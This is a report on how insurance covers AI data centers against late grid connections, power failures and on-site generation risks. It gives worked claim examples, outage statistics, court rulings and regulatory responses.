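Howden's figure of up to 72 months of added build time, which Lisay reported, matches the widest gap that Rabobank's ranges allow. If construction and the connection start on the same day, the slowest connection (84 months) arrives 72 months after the fastest building (12 months) is finished. Marsh's ranges give the same maximum. The figure is a worst case, though Howden may have reached it another way.

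The midpoints of Rabobank's ranges are 60 months for a connection and 18 for a building, a gap of 42 months. The gap is smaller for the largest AI campuses because they take longer to build. Hilco Global allows 36 to 60 months for them, so a campus might wait four years for power or might not wait at all. Utilities estimate that power will arrive about two years later than hyperscalers expect, according to a Bloom Energy survey that Energy Central summarized. Bloom has a reason to publicize long waits because it sells fuel cells to sites that can't wait for the grid, but the survey's estimate is still well below Howden's maximum. A gap of two to four years seems more typical than six.

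A six-year wait for power need not cause a six-year loss of insured income. A developer who knows that power will come in 2032 has little reason to finish a building in 2027. Cover for late opening counts from a scheduled date that the owner and insurer agree on before work starts, and a sensible schedule already includes the utility's date. The loss comes from delays beyond that date, such as when the utility promises power in March 2028, the builders plan for it, and the power arrives in December.

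### How many projects run late

Kathryn Burke of Marsh estimates that 50% to 60% of projects will run late. Two other estimates give similar numbers but measure capacity instead of projects. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported that as much as half of the capacity planned for that year could be late. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reported Goldman Sachs's prediction that only 50% to 60% of planned capacity would come online.

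SemiAnalysis thinks the talk of delay is overdone. According to Huxiu, SemiAnalysis traced the claim about half of 2026 capacity to a Bloomberg story based on data from the research firm Sightline Climate, which had found only 5 of 12 planned gigawatts under construction. SemiAnalysis checked satellite images and found that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves. Its forecast of North American hyperscale capacity at the end of 2026 had moved by just 1% in six months. It did find some long delays. A campus in New Jersey took ten months instead of four, and one for Oracle in New Mexico slipped from 2026 to 2029.

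In October, SemiAnalysis counted more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in advanced construction for delivery in 2027, most of it more than half finished (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, *Datacenters 2027*, 2026). A month later the firm cut its forecast of spending on AI chips, partly because of delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US capacity (EconoTimes, *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion*, 2026).

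Burke and SemiAnalysis could both be right, because Burke counts projects and compares them with their developers' hopes, while SemiAnalysis counts gigawatts and compares them with its own forecast, which presumably already discounts those hopes. Satellite images are also limited evidence here, since they can show cooling units on a roof but not whether the utility is ready to supply power. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), SemiAnalysis's own study of the grid, concluded that the grid can't add capacity fast enough and that well over half of new US data centers will run on their own power plants from 2028.

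The policy measures a delay from the date the developer's schedule sets, so that date matters more for insurance than an analyst's forecast.

### Delay from local opposition

Data centers lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026, which showed how much opposition a project can meet. These were probably places where opponents were already organized, so the result overstates hostility across the country. But Arshad also cites a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area. Allianz Commercial reports that local opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 US projects, worth almost $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026.

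Most of these disputes happen early in a project. According to Huxiu, SemiAnalysis argued in June that restrictions under discussion in 12 states were aimed only at projects in early planning, and that a ban in Maine affected less than 5 megawatts. A developer who loses a vote before breaking ground has wasted money on land and lawyers but usually has no construction policy yet. A dispute over the power line or substation when the building is half finished is more expensive, but construction insurance does not pay for that delay either.

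### How delay in start-up cover works

Delay in start-up cover, which some lawyers and insurers call advance loss of profits, is an optional addition to construction all risks insurance. Wilde, a lawyer at Bracewell, considers it essential but finds that the parties often negotiate it as an afterthought.

Suppose a data center is due to open on January 1 and has insured income of $20 million a month (about 130 megawatts at the rent in the earlier example). The summer before, a fire destroys the main transformer, and the site opens nine months late, on October 1.

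The insurer begins with the damage. The transformer was part of the insured works and the construction policy does not exclude fire, so the policy pays for a new one, less the deductible. Delay in start-up cover, which insures the lost income, normally follows the construction policy, so an exclusion that defeats the claim for the transformer usually defeats the claim for the rent as well.

The next factor is the effect on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the opening date. A site can't open without its main transformer, so all nine months count as delay. If the fire had destroyed office furniture instead, the builders could have replaced it while other work went on, and the site would still have opened on time. The policy would then have paid for the furniture but not for delay.

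The waiting period is two months. On construction projects, 30 to 90 days is common.

After that, the insurer pays until the site opens or the indemnity period ends. The indemnity period is the longest delay the policy will pay for, often 12 or 24 months. Policies differ on whether the waiting period counts toward it, which makes a $40 million difference for this owner in a long delay.

The income itself needs proof. The policy replaces what the owner would have earned, less any costs that the delay saved, such as electricity the building did not use. A signed lease makes this fairly simple. An owner with no tenant has to persuade the insurer that one would have come. If the tenant had agreed to take the building in stages, the rent in the calculation rises in stages too. The insured income of $20 million a month in the example is already net of saved costs, so the payment is:

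(9 − 2) × $20 million = $140 million

Many policies also pay for measures that shorten a delay, as long as they cost less than they save. If the owner spends $15 million to rent a temporary transformer and opens two months sooner, the insurer pays the $15 million and avoids paying $40 million for lost rent.

If there were no fire but the utility made the connection nine months late, the owner would lose nine months of income, or $180 million, and the policy would pay nothing.

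Real claims can involve both kinds of delay. Suppose the fire happens, but the utility was going to be six months late anyway. Policies generally compare the actual opening date with the date the site would have opened without the damage. On that basis, the fire caused only three months of the delay. After the waiting period, the insurer owes for one month. Both sides would hire scheduling experts to argue about the cause, because each month attributed to the utility takes $20 million off the claim.

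| Cause of the delay | Opening slips by | Policy pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fire destroys the transformer | 9 months | $140 million |
| Utility is late, no damage | 9 months | Nothing |
| Fire, but the utility would have been 6 months late anyway | 9 months | $20 million |
| Fire, and a new transformer takes 3 years | 36 months | $240 million |

The last row assumes an indemnity period of 12 months that starts after the waiting period. The owner loses $720 million and recovers a third of it. Long waits for equipment therefore make an ordinary fire much more expensive for the insurer, up to the limit, and for the owner, who bears any loss beyond it. Clyde & Co warns that the wait for a replacement gas turbine could use up the entire limit for delay. Gallagher argues that insurers' models of delay now need to include replacement times for specialized equipment.

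The damage also has to be to property the policy covers. If a tornado wrecks the utility's unfinished substation, the data center's owner does not own the damaged property. To cover the resulting delay, the owner needs an extension for damage at a utility's or supplier's premises. Insurers often give such extensions a much lower limit than the main policy.

### What the claims show

Allianz Commercial analyzed 221 data center claims from across the industry, worth about €677 million, or roughly €3 million each. Fire accounted for well over half of the value, followed by natural catastrophes, deliberate acts such as crime and hacking, and power failure. Water damage caused the most claims. Some losses were far larger than the average, including a delay in start-up caused by power disturbances at a hyperscale site, which Allianz lists among claims that cost between €50 million and €100 million.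 Allianz does not explain what the disturbances did, but they presumably damaged equipment, since delay cover would not normally have paid otherwise.

Zurich North America, another large insurer, has a different record of construction losses. Its *Data center risks right now* (2026) lists severe weather as the leading cause of loss on US data centers under construction in each of the past three years. Before that, severe weather was not in the top three. Hot work (welding, cutting and other jobs that make sparks) comes second, and equipment losses third. One tornado at a data center site was among the leading causes of loss in Zurich's builder's risk business in 2025.

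The two differ because Allianz's sample is more than half European by number and seems to include many operating data centers, while Zurich's covers American building sites, increasingly in states with tornadoes and hail. Zurich attributes this shift to developers moving inland to find sites. The search for power, which Howden's Adam described, also pushes them inland.

Late grid connections do not appear in either ranking, but the rankings can't show how common they are. Claims records contain only insured losses, and a utility's delay normally produces no valid claim if nothing was damaged. Burke's estimate and the satellite counts are much less precise than insurers' files, but they are better evidence of how often power arrives late.

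### What else a delay does to a project's insurance

A construction policy covers a fixed period, so a project that runs nine months late needs nine more months of cover. The insurer may charge more for the extension or change the terms, and the owner has little chance of finding another insurer when the building is three-quarters finished. If work stops altogether, the owner may lose cover. Clyde & Co advise insurers to include clauses on the cessation of works, in case a fall in the market makes projects unviable. Depending on the wording, such a clause could also apply to a site that stops work to wait for electricity.

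Warranties keep running while a project waits for power. A manufacturer might guarantee a transformer for 12 months after it first runs or 18 months after delivery, whichever ends sooner. If the transformer arrives on time but the grid connection comes two years later, the warranty expires before anyone switches the transformer on. Construction policies typically exclude the cost of fixing a defective part, so the owner may have to pay for a repair that the manufacturer would have made for free under the warranty.

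Developers often import equipment months early to protect their schedules, then store it in other companies' warehouses. Stuart Freeman, a construction specialist at Gallagher, says that a major project's policy might cover $10 million to $20 million of property stored off site. One of Gallagher's data center clients had $130 million of equipment in storage, bought ahead of new tariffs, and needed its policy amended. If the warehouse had burned down under the usual terms, at least $110 million of equipment would have been uninsured, and the project would have gone to the back of the queue for replacements. For equipment in transit, the owner needs separate delay cover in the cargo policy to replace lost income.

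Storing equipment on the building site also has risks. Zurich North America describes a project where equipment sat in unheated rooms during a sudden cold spell. When the air warmed, water condensed on critical components and corroded them.

Chips are the most expensive equipment to leave idle. They lose value as newer models come out, and a tenant who leases them pays for them whether they run or not. Rabobank estimates that idle clusters of chips cost $3 billion to $5 billion a year in depreciation and lost revenue. The landlord's delay cover would not pay for any of these losses even after a fire, and property insurers do not cover chips that lose value without being damaged.

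Power that arrives in stages can also leave tenants' servers running next to a construction site, where the work can start a fire. If the utility can supply only 40 of 130 megawatts on time, the owner will probably open one hall and keep building the rest. In a 2025 loss at a site Zurich insured, a welder's spark landed on an air filter after the cooling systems were installed but before the permanent fire protection was. The fire overwhelmed the fire blankets workers had put up.

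After a fire at a partly open site, business interruption insurance covers lost rent from the open hall, and delay in start-up insurance covers lost rent from the unfinished halls. Zurich warns that the two losses can be hard to separate and that owners and insurers may dispute which policy applies. It now sells a construction policy with up to 12 months of property cover for finished sections, and Gallagher has designed a program for the same handover from construction to property cover. Both firms profit from filling this gap, but it does exist, because construction and property insurers have traditionally assessed a site one after the other.

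Late power also makes testing harder. Engineers normally test a new data center with large electric heaters that imitate the servers. Without the full grid supply, they have to test the building in parts or bring in temporary generators. Allianz Commercial lists temporary systems, hidden defects and time pressure among the reasons small errors during testing grow into large losses. It also warns that refurbished turbines and temporary power systems can bring new fire and reliability risks. Many construction policies cover testing for only a set number of weeks, so an owner who tests on generators in the spring and again when grid power arrives in the winter may need to buy more weeks of cover.

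### Other ways to recover the cost of late power

An owner whose utility is late might try to recover its losses under a contract. Builders commonly agree to pay a fixed sum for each day they finish late, up to a cap. At a hypothetical $500,000 a day with a $120 million cap, the payments would stop after 240 days. But a builder who finishes on time owes nothing when the utility is late, and a builder who has to wait for the utility can usually claim extra time. US utilities tend to promise reasonable efforts instead of a firm date, and they accept little liability for delays.

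Contracts work better when a private company supplies the power. Marsh recommends that the owner of a power plant and its customer agree in advance who bears the cost of outages, and how the plant must perform in tests before the customer accepts it. A customer with enough bargaining power could also demand a payment for each day the power is late. The supplier would still insist on a cap, and the customer could collect only what the supplier was able to pay.

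A surety bond helps with that last problem. If a contractor goes bankrupt or abandons the job, the company that issued the bond pays for someone else to finish it, up to the amount of the bond. The bond doesn't cover an excused delay, such as waiting for the grid, because that isn't a breach of contract. Utilities don't usually give bonds to their customers. More often, customers give security to the utility, and BloombergNEF describes rules that make large power users commit money to keep their place in the queue.

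The remaining option is specialist cover for delay without damage. The policy lists the events it covers, such as a supplier's insolvency or a late permit, and pays if one of them postpones the opening. A parametric version could pay a set amount for each day the site lacks grid power after an agreed date. Either can fill the gap in principle, but a utility's lateness is hard to insure.

The main obstacle to insuring against late power is that it is so likely. If the site in the example had a 50% chance of a nine-month delay, a policy on the same terms as before would cost the insurer $70 million on average (half of $140 million). The premium would have to be higher than that, and few owners would pay so much for cover that pays at most $140 million. Developers also talk to the utility every week and know more than the insurer about when power will arrive, so those expecting a delay would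 be the keenest to buy. And one late transmission line can hold up every data center in a county, which would bring the insurer many claims at once.

An insurer can reduce these problems by covering only very long delays. With a 12-month waiting period, the insurer would pay only if the delay lasted more than a year, which is unlikely, and the premium would be much lower. The owner would still bear the full $180 million cost of the nine-month delay in the example.

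## How business interruption insurance treats a power failure

Once a data center is open, a power failure immediately costs it income, and business interruption cover replaces delay cover. Physical damage must still trigger the payout. A fire, a wrecked substation or an order from the grid operator can each shut a site for two days, but the owner may recover half of the loss or none of it, depending on the cause.

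Suppose a site earns $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day, after subtracting the costs it would save by shutting down. It loses power for 48 hours, which costs it about $5.5 million. Its policies have a 24-hour waiting period.

| Event | Cover that could respond | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fire destroys the site's switchgear | Ordinary business interruption | $2.7 million |
| Tornado wrecks the utility's substation | Utility service interruption | $2.7 million |
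| Grid disturbance damages nothing | Non-damage cover only | Nothing without it |
| Grid operator orders a cut in demand | Non-damage cover, if it includes such orders | Nothing without it |

In the last three rows, the site's backup must also have failed. The batteries might not have taken the load, or the diesel might have run out when flooded roads stopped the next delivery. If the backup works, the site pays for fuel but has no interruption to claim for.

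### Damage on the site

In the simplest case, a fire destroys the switchgear. The property policy pays to replace it, and the policy's business interruption section pays for the second day of lost income. If a fault inside a machine causes the damage, the owner usually needs equipment breakdown cover instead. Investigators can't always tell whether a fire or an electrical fault came first, so many owners buy both covers from one insurer, or have two insurers agree in advance to share a disputed claim.

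It is harder to tell which policy covers a cyberattack. Wilde, the Bracewell lawyer, points out that many property policies have broad cyber exclusions, while a separate cyber policy may not pay for physical damage. If an attacker overheated the site's batteries until they burned, neither policy might cover the full loss. If the attack only shut down the site's control systems, the operator would normally claim lost income under the cyber policy. But cyber policies commonly exclude failures of outside infrastructure, so they usually don't cover an attack on the utility.

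There is an old argument that losing power is itself damage. In December 1998 a short power failure at a data center in Tucson, Arizona, wiped the working memory of mainframes belonging to Ingram Micro, a computer distributor. Ingram Micro's insurer said the machines still worked and so had suffered no physical damage. In 2000 a federal court disagreed, holding that physical damage included loss of use and functionality. That ruling is not a reliable basis for a claim today, because many insurers have since excluded data from property policies, and most American courts required some physical change to property in the lawsuits over pandemic closures.

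A claim is harder to settle when a grid failure damages equipment on the site. Suppose the grid goes down without being damaged, and a battery system at the data center burns out as it takes the load. The owner would argue that the burnt equipment stopped the servers, since the site would otherwise have kept running. The insurer might answer that the grid failure stopped them, and that the policy excludes power failures that begin off the site. Data center industry practice supports the owner's argument. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, do not count grid failures as a cause of outages, because they expect a data center to survive them. A court would still go by the wording of the policy.

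### Damage at the utility's substation or line

Standard American property policies exclude power failures that begin off the site. An owner can buy back part of that cover with a utility service interruption extension, which pays for lost income when insured damage to the utility's property cuts the supply. If a tornado wrecks the substation, the owner in the example recovers $2.7 million.

The extension pays only if the damage comes from a cause the owner's policy covers, so a flooded substation brings no payment if the owner has no flood insurance. If the utility's transformer fails internally, the owner needs the version of the extension that comes with equipment breakdown cover. Many extensions also exclude overhead transmission and distribution lines, or cover them only within a set distance of the site, such as a mile. Insurers restrict cover for lines because one ice storm can bring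 down hundreds of miles of them and cut power to thousands of customers at once. But for a data center that draws its power over a long high-voltage line, the excluded line may be the part of its supply most likely to fail.

The waiting period matters just as much for a short outage, and policies differ in how they apply it. Most deduct it, but some cover an outage from its first minute if it lasts longer than 24 hours.

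| Terms of the utility service extension | Payment on the $5.5 million loss |
|---|---|
| 12-hour waiting period | $4.1 million |
| 24-hour waiting period | $2.7 million |
| 72-hour waiting period | Nothing |
| 24-hour test, then cover from the start | $5.5 million |
| 24-hour waiting period, $1 million limit | $1 million |
| Damaged line is beyond the distance limit | Nothing |

A two-day outage costs this site about half a percent of its yearly income, which most owners could absorb. The limit on the extension matters more in a long outage. If the utility needs six months to replace a large transformer and no temporary supply is available, the site loses about $500 million. A $25 million limit would cover nine days of that loss.

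Wilde warns that cover for losses at other companies' premises often has a low limit or a restrictive trigger. Gallagher, the broker, lists transmission failures and events at shared substations among the gaps in data center insurance. Tom Harper, a managing director there, says the gap between what operators assume is insured and what their policies pay for is widening. Neither firm is neutral, since Gallagher earns money by closing such gaps and Wilde represents policyholders, but any owner can check the limit and trigger by reading the extension.

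### Disturbances that leave the grid intact

The best-documented example of data centers losing grid power without a blackout comes from Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the line's automatic controls then tried three times from each end to restore it. Controls normally do this because many faults clear by themselves, but this one was permanent, so the line faulted six times in 82 seconds.

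Each fault lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. The utility's protection worked properly every time. But about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centers, disappeared from the grid because the data centers' own controls switched them to backup power. The utility's equipment disconnected none of it.

Many of those controls count voltage dips. If they detect three within a minute, they typically switch the building to backup power until someone reconnects it to the grid by hand. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours.

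When a grid suddenly loses demand, it has too much power. Frequency and voltage both rose, though not dangerously, and operators brought the voltage back to normal by switching off equipment that supports it. NERC warned that larger sudden drops in demand could become a serious problem as data centers grow.

A larger disconnection followed on July 22, 2026, when another 230,000-volt line failed in Northern Virginia and data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts left the grid, according to PJM, which runs the grid there and across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. The voltage rose when the first group of data centers disconnected, which caused a second group, drawing about 1,100 megawatts, to disconnect too. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes.

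These events probably produced few claims for lost income. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services but was writing in a personal capacity, describes such a switch to backup as a clean success from inside the building, because the servers never stop. But if a site's generators had failed an hour later, its owner would have had a weak claim. The owner could invoke a utility service extension, since a broken lightning arrester is damage at the utility, but the insurer could reply that the grid was available again within a tenth of a second and that the site's own settings kept it disconnected. On that reading, the interruption was shorter than the waiting period.

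A blackout can also happen with little damage, because protective equipment disconnects lines and power plants before they are harmed. In August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio spread across the northeastern US and Ontario, cutting power to about 50 million people. Wakefern, a group of supermarkets, claimed for spoiled food under a policy that required physical damage to off-site electrical equipment. Its insurer refused to pay because the grid had been shut down to prevent damage. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Wakefern in 2009, reasoning that a grid physically unable to deliver power was physically damaged. The ruling helps data center owners in New Jersey whose policies don't define "physical damage". Courts in Virginia and Texas aren't bound by it, so an owner there would have to persuade them to adopt the same reading.

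### How regulators responded to the disconnections

NERC formed a task force on large loads in October 2024 and issued a formal alert in September 2025 (Lauby, *NERC Large Load Actions*, 2026). In May 2026 it issued a more serious alert with seven "Essential Actions" for the companies that plan and run the grid, such as collecting data on how large computing sites behave during faults. The companies had to answer 33 questions by August 3 but faced no penalty for not taking the actions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (*NERC alert moves data centers from emerging risks to planning obligations*, 2026).

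On July 16, six days before the record event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of 2026. Proposed standards passed NERC's final industry ballot in October and would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100,000 volts or higher (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM does not expect the most important requirement until 2027. That requirement will set how deep and how long a voltage dip a data center must ride through without leaving the grid. Texas has had its own ride-through rule since August 1, 2026.

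Such rules could change what owners claim for. Savalia writes that staying connected means letting a disturbance reach further into the building than current designs allow. If that occasionally damages a power supply or a cooling pump, the owner will meet an ordinary policy's requirement for physical damage.

### Ordered cuts in demand

When power is short, grid operators sometimes tell large customers to stop using it. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, allows the state's grid operator to have new users of 75 megawatts or more disconnected or switched to their own backup generators during an emergency.

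Ordinary business interruption cover doesn't pay when nothing is damaged. Equipment breakdown policies require a broken machine, and cyber policies require an attack on a computer system. Civil authority cover normally pays when officials close off an area because of damage nearby, but an order to reduce power doesn't block access to the site.

An owner has a better argument if the shortage began with damage. In February 2021, a cold spell froze power plants and gas wells in Texas, and the grid operator ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts. A business with a utility service extension could argue that frozen equipment had caused its outage. Its insurer could respond that equipment that worked again after thawing had never been damaged, or that the policy covered the local utility's property but not a distant gas well.

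Even a policy that doesn't require physical damage may not pay for a power cut. Some wordings, common in Britain, exclude a supplier's deliberate act unless its only purpose was to protect life or the supply system. An emergency cut arguably qualifies for that exception, since it may prevent the whole grid from collapsing. A cut that the customer agreed to in return for an earlier connection probably doesn't. Insurance also covers uncertain events, and an owner who agrees to interruptions knows that some will happen. Savalia reports that FERC has told six grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large users, including service for those willing to be curtailed.

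Wilde adds that new rules on power, water or emissions could force a site to change how it operates, and advises owners to check whether their policies cover losses from regulation. This coverage may not matter for most ordered power cuts, because they tend to last hours. A site with working generators would keep running, and one without them would usually have power back before a 24-hour waiting period ended.

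### Cover that does not need damage

If a non-damage business interruption policy lists grid supply failure as a covered event, the owner in the example recovers $2.7 million after the 24-hour wait, just as if a tornado had hit the substation. The owner still has to prove the lost income, and the policy pays nothing for events it doesn't list. Insurers usually offer much lower limits for this cover than for fire. An undamaged grid can fail across several states, so many owners would claim at the same time.

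Some companies already buy a version of business interruption insurance for computing they rent. In a 2026 Uptime Institute survey, 18% of 348 organizations said they insured against outages at cloud providers (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, *Annual outage analysis 2026*).

A parametric policy also removes the need to prove a loss. Suppose the policy pays $100,000 for every hour that the site's substation has no grid supply, starting after the eighth hour, up to $5 million. In the 48-hour outage it pays for 40 hours, or $4 million. That is more than the ordinary policy would have paid after damage, and the money could arrive within weeks because the insurer can settle the claim from a voltage recorder's readings.

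The weakness is that the recorder doesn't measure what the owner lost. Insurers call this basis risk, and it can favor either side.

| What happens | Owner's loss | Parametric payment |
|---|---|---|
| Grid is dead for 48 hours and backup fails | $5.5 million | $4 million |
| Grid is dead for 48 hours and backup works | Diesel and overtime | $4 million |
| Grid is dead for 6 hours, backup fails and servers take 48 more to restart | $6.2 million | Nothing |
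| A switch on the site fails for 48 hours | $5.5 million | Nothing |

Changing the trigger creates a different problem. A policy that paid whenever a site drew no power from the grid would have paid in July 2026 for data centers that had switched to backup and lost nothing. A policy that paid when the servers lost power would track the loss closely, but it would cover failures caused by the owner's maintenance as well as failures of the grid, so the insurer would want to inspect the site and charge accordingly. Some contracts also cap the payment at the loss the owner can show, which brings back some of the dispute over losses that the owner bought the policy to avoid.

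For these reasons, sellers tend to present parametric cover as an addition to business interruption insurance. Insurance Business' *As data centres expand across Australia and New Zealand insurers are rethinking* describes it as filling gaps left by low limits, deductibles, waiting periods and excluded causes. In the example, a parametric policy could pay for the first 24 hours, and the business interruption policy would pay from the second day.

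### How often power fails and what it costs

The latest Uptime Institute survey, from April and May 2026, is the best independent evidence on outages, though some of its findings rest on few answers. Of 715 operators, 47% had an outage with some impact in the past three years, down from 74% in 2020. Nearly three quarters of those operators said their worst outage was negligible or minimal, and 10% called it serious or severe.

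Of the 85 operators who answered, 56% said power was the main cause of their most recent such outage, up from 45% in 2025. With a sample that small, the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower, so the rise may be chance. The survey report also suggests that 2025 was the unusual year, since power's share was above half in the two years before it.

Multiplying these shares gives a very rough estimate that about 2.6% of operators had a serious power outage in three years, or just under 1% a year. This assumes that power causes the same share of serious outages as of other outages. At that rate, the $2.7 million payment in the example would cost an insurer less than $30,000 a year on average. Cover for short outages should be cheap for a typical data center, if insurers believe the survey applies to the site they are asked to insure.

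The findings of *Annual outage analysis 2026* may not apply to a new AI site. The report mostly leaves out large AI data centers because most have only just opened, and it notes that developers built some of them quickly to designs with little backup. It also reports that operators short of equipment have bought secondhand or unfamiliar substitutes, and suggests that these contributed to several failures.

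When 129 operators chose up to three usual causes of their power outages, 39% named the battery systems, 34% the switches that move the site off the grid, and 28% the generators. An equipment breakdown policy could cover any of these if a part physically failed, but it might not cover a switch that didn't operate because someone had set it wrongly. Mistakes are common. Of the operators who had an outage, 89% said better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it.

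Most outages are also short. Of the 122 publicly reported in 2025 that Uptime tracked, 55% ended within 12 hours. Many of these involved software or damaged cables rather than power. If power failures last about as long, a 24-hour waiting period would exclude most of them from cover.

Seventy-seven operators estimated the cost of an outage they rated significant or worse. The cost was under $100,000 for 29% of them, between $100,000 and $1 million for 52%, and more than $1 million for 19%, or about 15 operators. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Analysis shows power outages cost US electricity customers billions* puts the cost of major outages to all US customers at $121 billion in 2024, but it doesn't separate out data centers, most of which have backup power.

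### Credits owed to tenants

A landlord usually promises its tenants a level of service, such as power for 99.999% of the year, and owes them a rent credit if it falls short. A single 45-minute failure exceeds the total downtime that such a promise allows over eight years.

Parametrix, a Lloyd's of London agency that sells insurance for such events, estimates that a 45-minute outage at a large data center (100 megawatts, according to Insurance Times) could cost $24 million in credits and more than 40% of the year's cash flow (Recamara, 2026, *SLA exposure is biggest operational risk for data centers*). The hypothetical 100-megawatt site described earlier earns $500,000 a day in rent, so $24 million is 48 days' rent. Leases commonly cap credits at a month's rent or less, so the estimate seems to assume either much higher rents or unusually harsh terms. *Data centres and the insurance gap*,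 by the British law firm Browne Jacobson, also states that an interruption of under an hour can eliminate months of revenue. The Uptime survey suggests that losses on this scale have been rare so far, though few of its respondents run sites with a single very large tenant.

Insurance Times reports that insurers dislike covering these credits because they fall due when the power stops, regardless of fault. Liability policies mainly cover harm for which the law would hold the owner responsible, and they tend to exclude sums owed only because the owner promised to pay them. After a fire, a business interruption policy may treat a credit as lost rent, but without damage it pays nothing. In *Data Centre Market Update* (2026), the broker Lockton calls lost revenue from missed service levels a major gap that is drawing buyers toward parametric policies.

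A landlord can often limit its loss more cheaply through the lease, which can cap the credits it owes or waive them when the utility fails for longer than the agreed fuel reserve lasts. This only moves the loss to the tenant, whose credit was probably too small anyway because the lease ties it to the rent rather than to revenue from the servers.

### Proving what an AI data center lost

Even when a policy clearly applies, the insurer and the policyholder may disagree about the amount of the loss. A landlord can cite a signed lease as evidence of lost rent, as in a claim for delay. A company selling AI services may find its lost income very hard to prove, depending on how it charges customers.

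If customers pay for each request, a 48-hour outage stops sales, but some customers will make the same requests once service returns, and the insurer will want to subtract those sales from the claim. If customers pay a monthly subscription, the same outage may not reduce that month's revenue. The damage appears later, as cancellations, and the company has to show that people left because of the outage and not because a rival released a better model.

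A company with several data centers can also move work away from a site that loses power. Its customers may then notice only slower replies, and the insurer will argue that the site's share of revenue was never lost. The company can claim the extra cost of running the work elsewhere if its policy covers extra expense and it kept records of what it moved.

An interruption to training is even harder to value, because a model in training has no customers yet. S&P Global's *The AI Revolution's Power Problem* (2026) warns that a power cut can corrupt a long training run and force engineers to start from scratch, but in practice they save copies of the model during training. *Annual outage analysis 2026* notes that training sites repeatedly stop and restart their runs when components fail, so a site that loses power should usually lose the hours of training since the last saved copy plus the time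 it was down.

Suppose the $1 billion site trains models for its owner, and renting the same computing would cost $2.7 million a day. A two-day outage that also destroys three hours of work wastes about $5.8 million of computing. The owner might claim that amount, but the insurer might say that no sale was lost and that the model will be finished two days late. If the owner replies that the delay will reduce its sales next year, it has to prove revenue from a product that doesn't exist yet.

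Wilde also sees a dispute over when the loss ends. A standard policy pays for the "period of restoration", which runs until the owner has repaired the damage or should have. A tenant that moved its work to a competitor during the outage may not return once power is restored. Owners can buy an extended period of indemnity, which continues payments for, say, another 90 days while business recovers.

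Large sites also have many insurers, and Wilde warns that their policies may have different wordings and claims procedures. One insurer may accept the owner's method of counting lost sales while another rejects it. Wilde recommends agreeing on consistent wording and a claims procedure when buying the cover. The owner and insurers can also agree in advance on a daily value for the loss, such as $2.7 million, so that only the length of the outage is left to dispute. Insurers will want to see the accounts first, and last year's figure may already be too low for a fast-growing AI company.

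### Who pays when no policy does

On November 25, 2026, Wood's *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* reported that three prudential regulators, the authorities that check whether financial firms are sound, had given three different answers on data center outages, none of which covered who pays when a facility goes offline. This is partly because a prudential regulator's job is to judge whether an insurer or a bank could survive a large outage, and it can leave contracts and courts to decide who owes what.

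US utilities' terms of service usually limit their liability for an interruption, often to cases of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. So if the grid fails for two days without damage and the backup power runs out, the landlord gives its tenants whatever credit the lease requires, and the tenants bear the rest of their lost sales. Neither can recover its loss from an insurer unless it had bought non-damage or parametric cover.

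## What changes when a data center generates its own power

A developer who can't wait for the utility to connect a data center can build a power plant on the site, which may avoid a delay that insurance would not have covered. The owner then depends on machines that can break, burn or run out of fuel. Losses from these failures are easier to insure than losses from a late grid connection, but few insurers are used to covering a power station and a data center as one risk.

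### How much on-site power is planned and how much is running

By November 2026, BloombergNEF had counted 181 gigawatts of gas plants that developers had announced alongside data centers worldwide. The US accounted for 165 gigawatts of that total, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). BloombergNEF presents the figure as a measure of how big the trend could get, not as a forecast.

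A developer can announce a plant without having money, a permit or a customer. Fermi America says its Project Matador in Texas, planned for up to 17 gigawatts, is under construction. But *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, by the research firm Cleanview, reported that satellite images had shown no noticeable work there for months. Fermi had not signed a tenant and couldn't raise the money to build without one.

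The table groups plants by how far along they are. Its figures come from EconoTimes, Cleanview founder Thomas in *Bypassing the Grid*, and Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

| Stage (US plants) | Capacity | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 165 GW | November | EconoTimes, on BloombergNEF |
| Announced | Over 115 GW | October | Newsroom America, on Cleanview |
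| Permitted, not yet under construction | 32 GW | June | Thomas |
| Leased by AI labs | Over 10 GW | June | Thomas |
| Under construction | 15.8 GW | October | Newsroom America, on Cleanview |
| Running | 4.9 GW | October | Newsroom America, on Cleanview |

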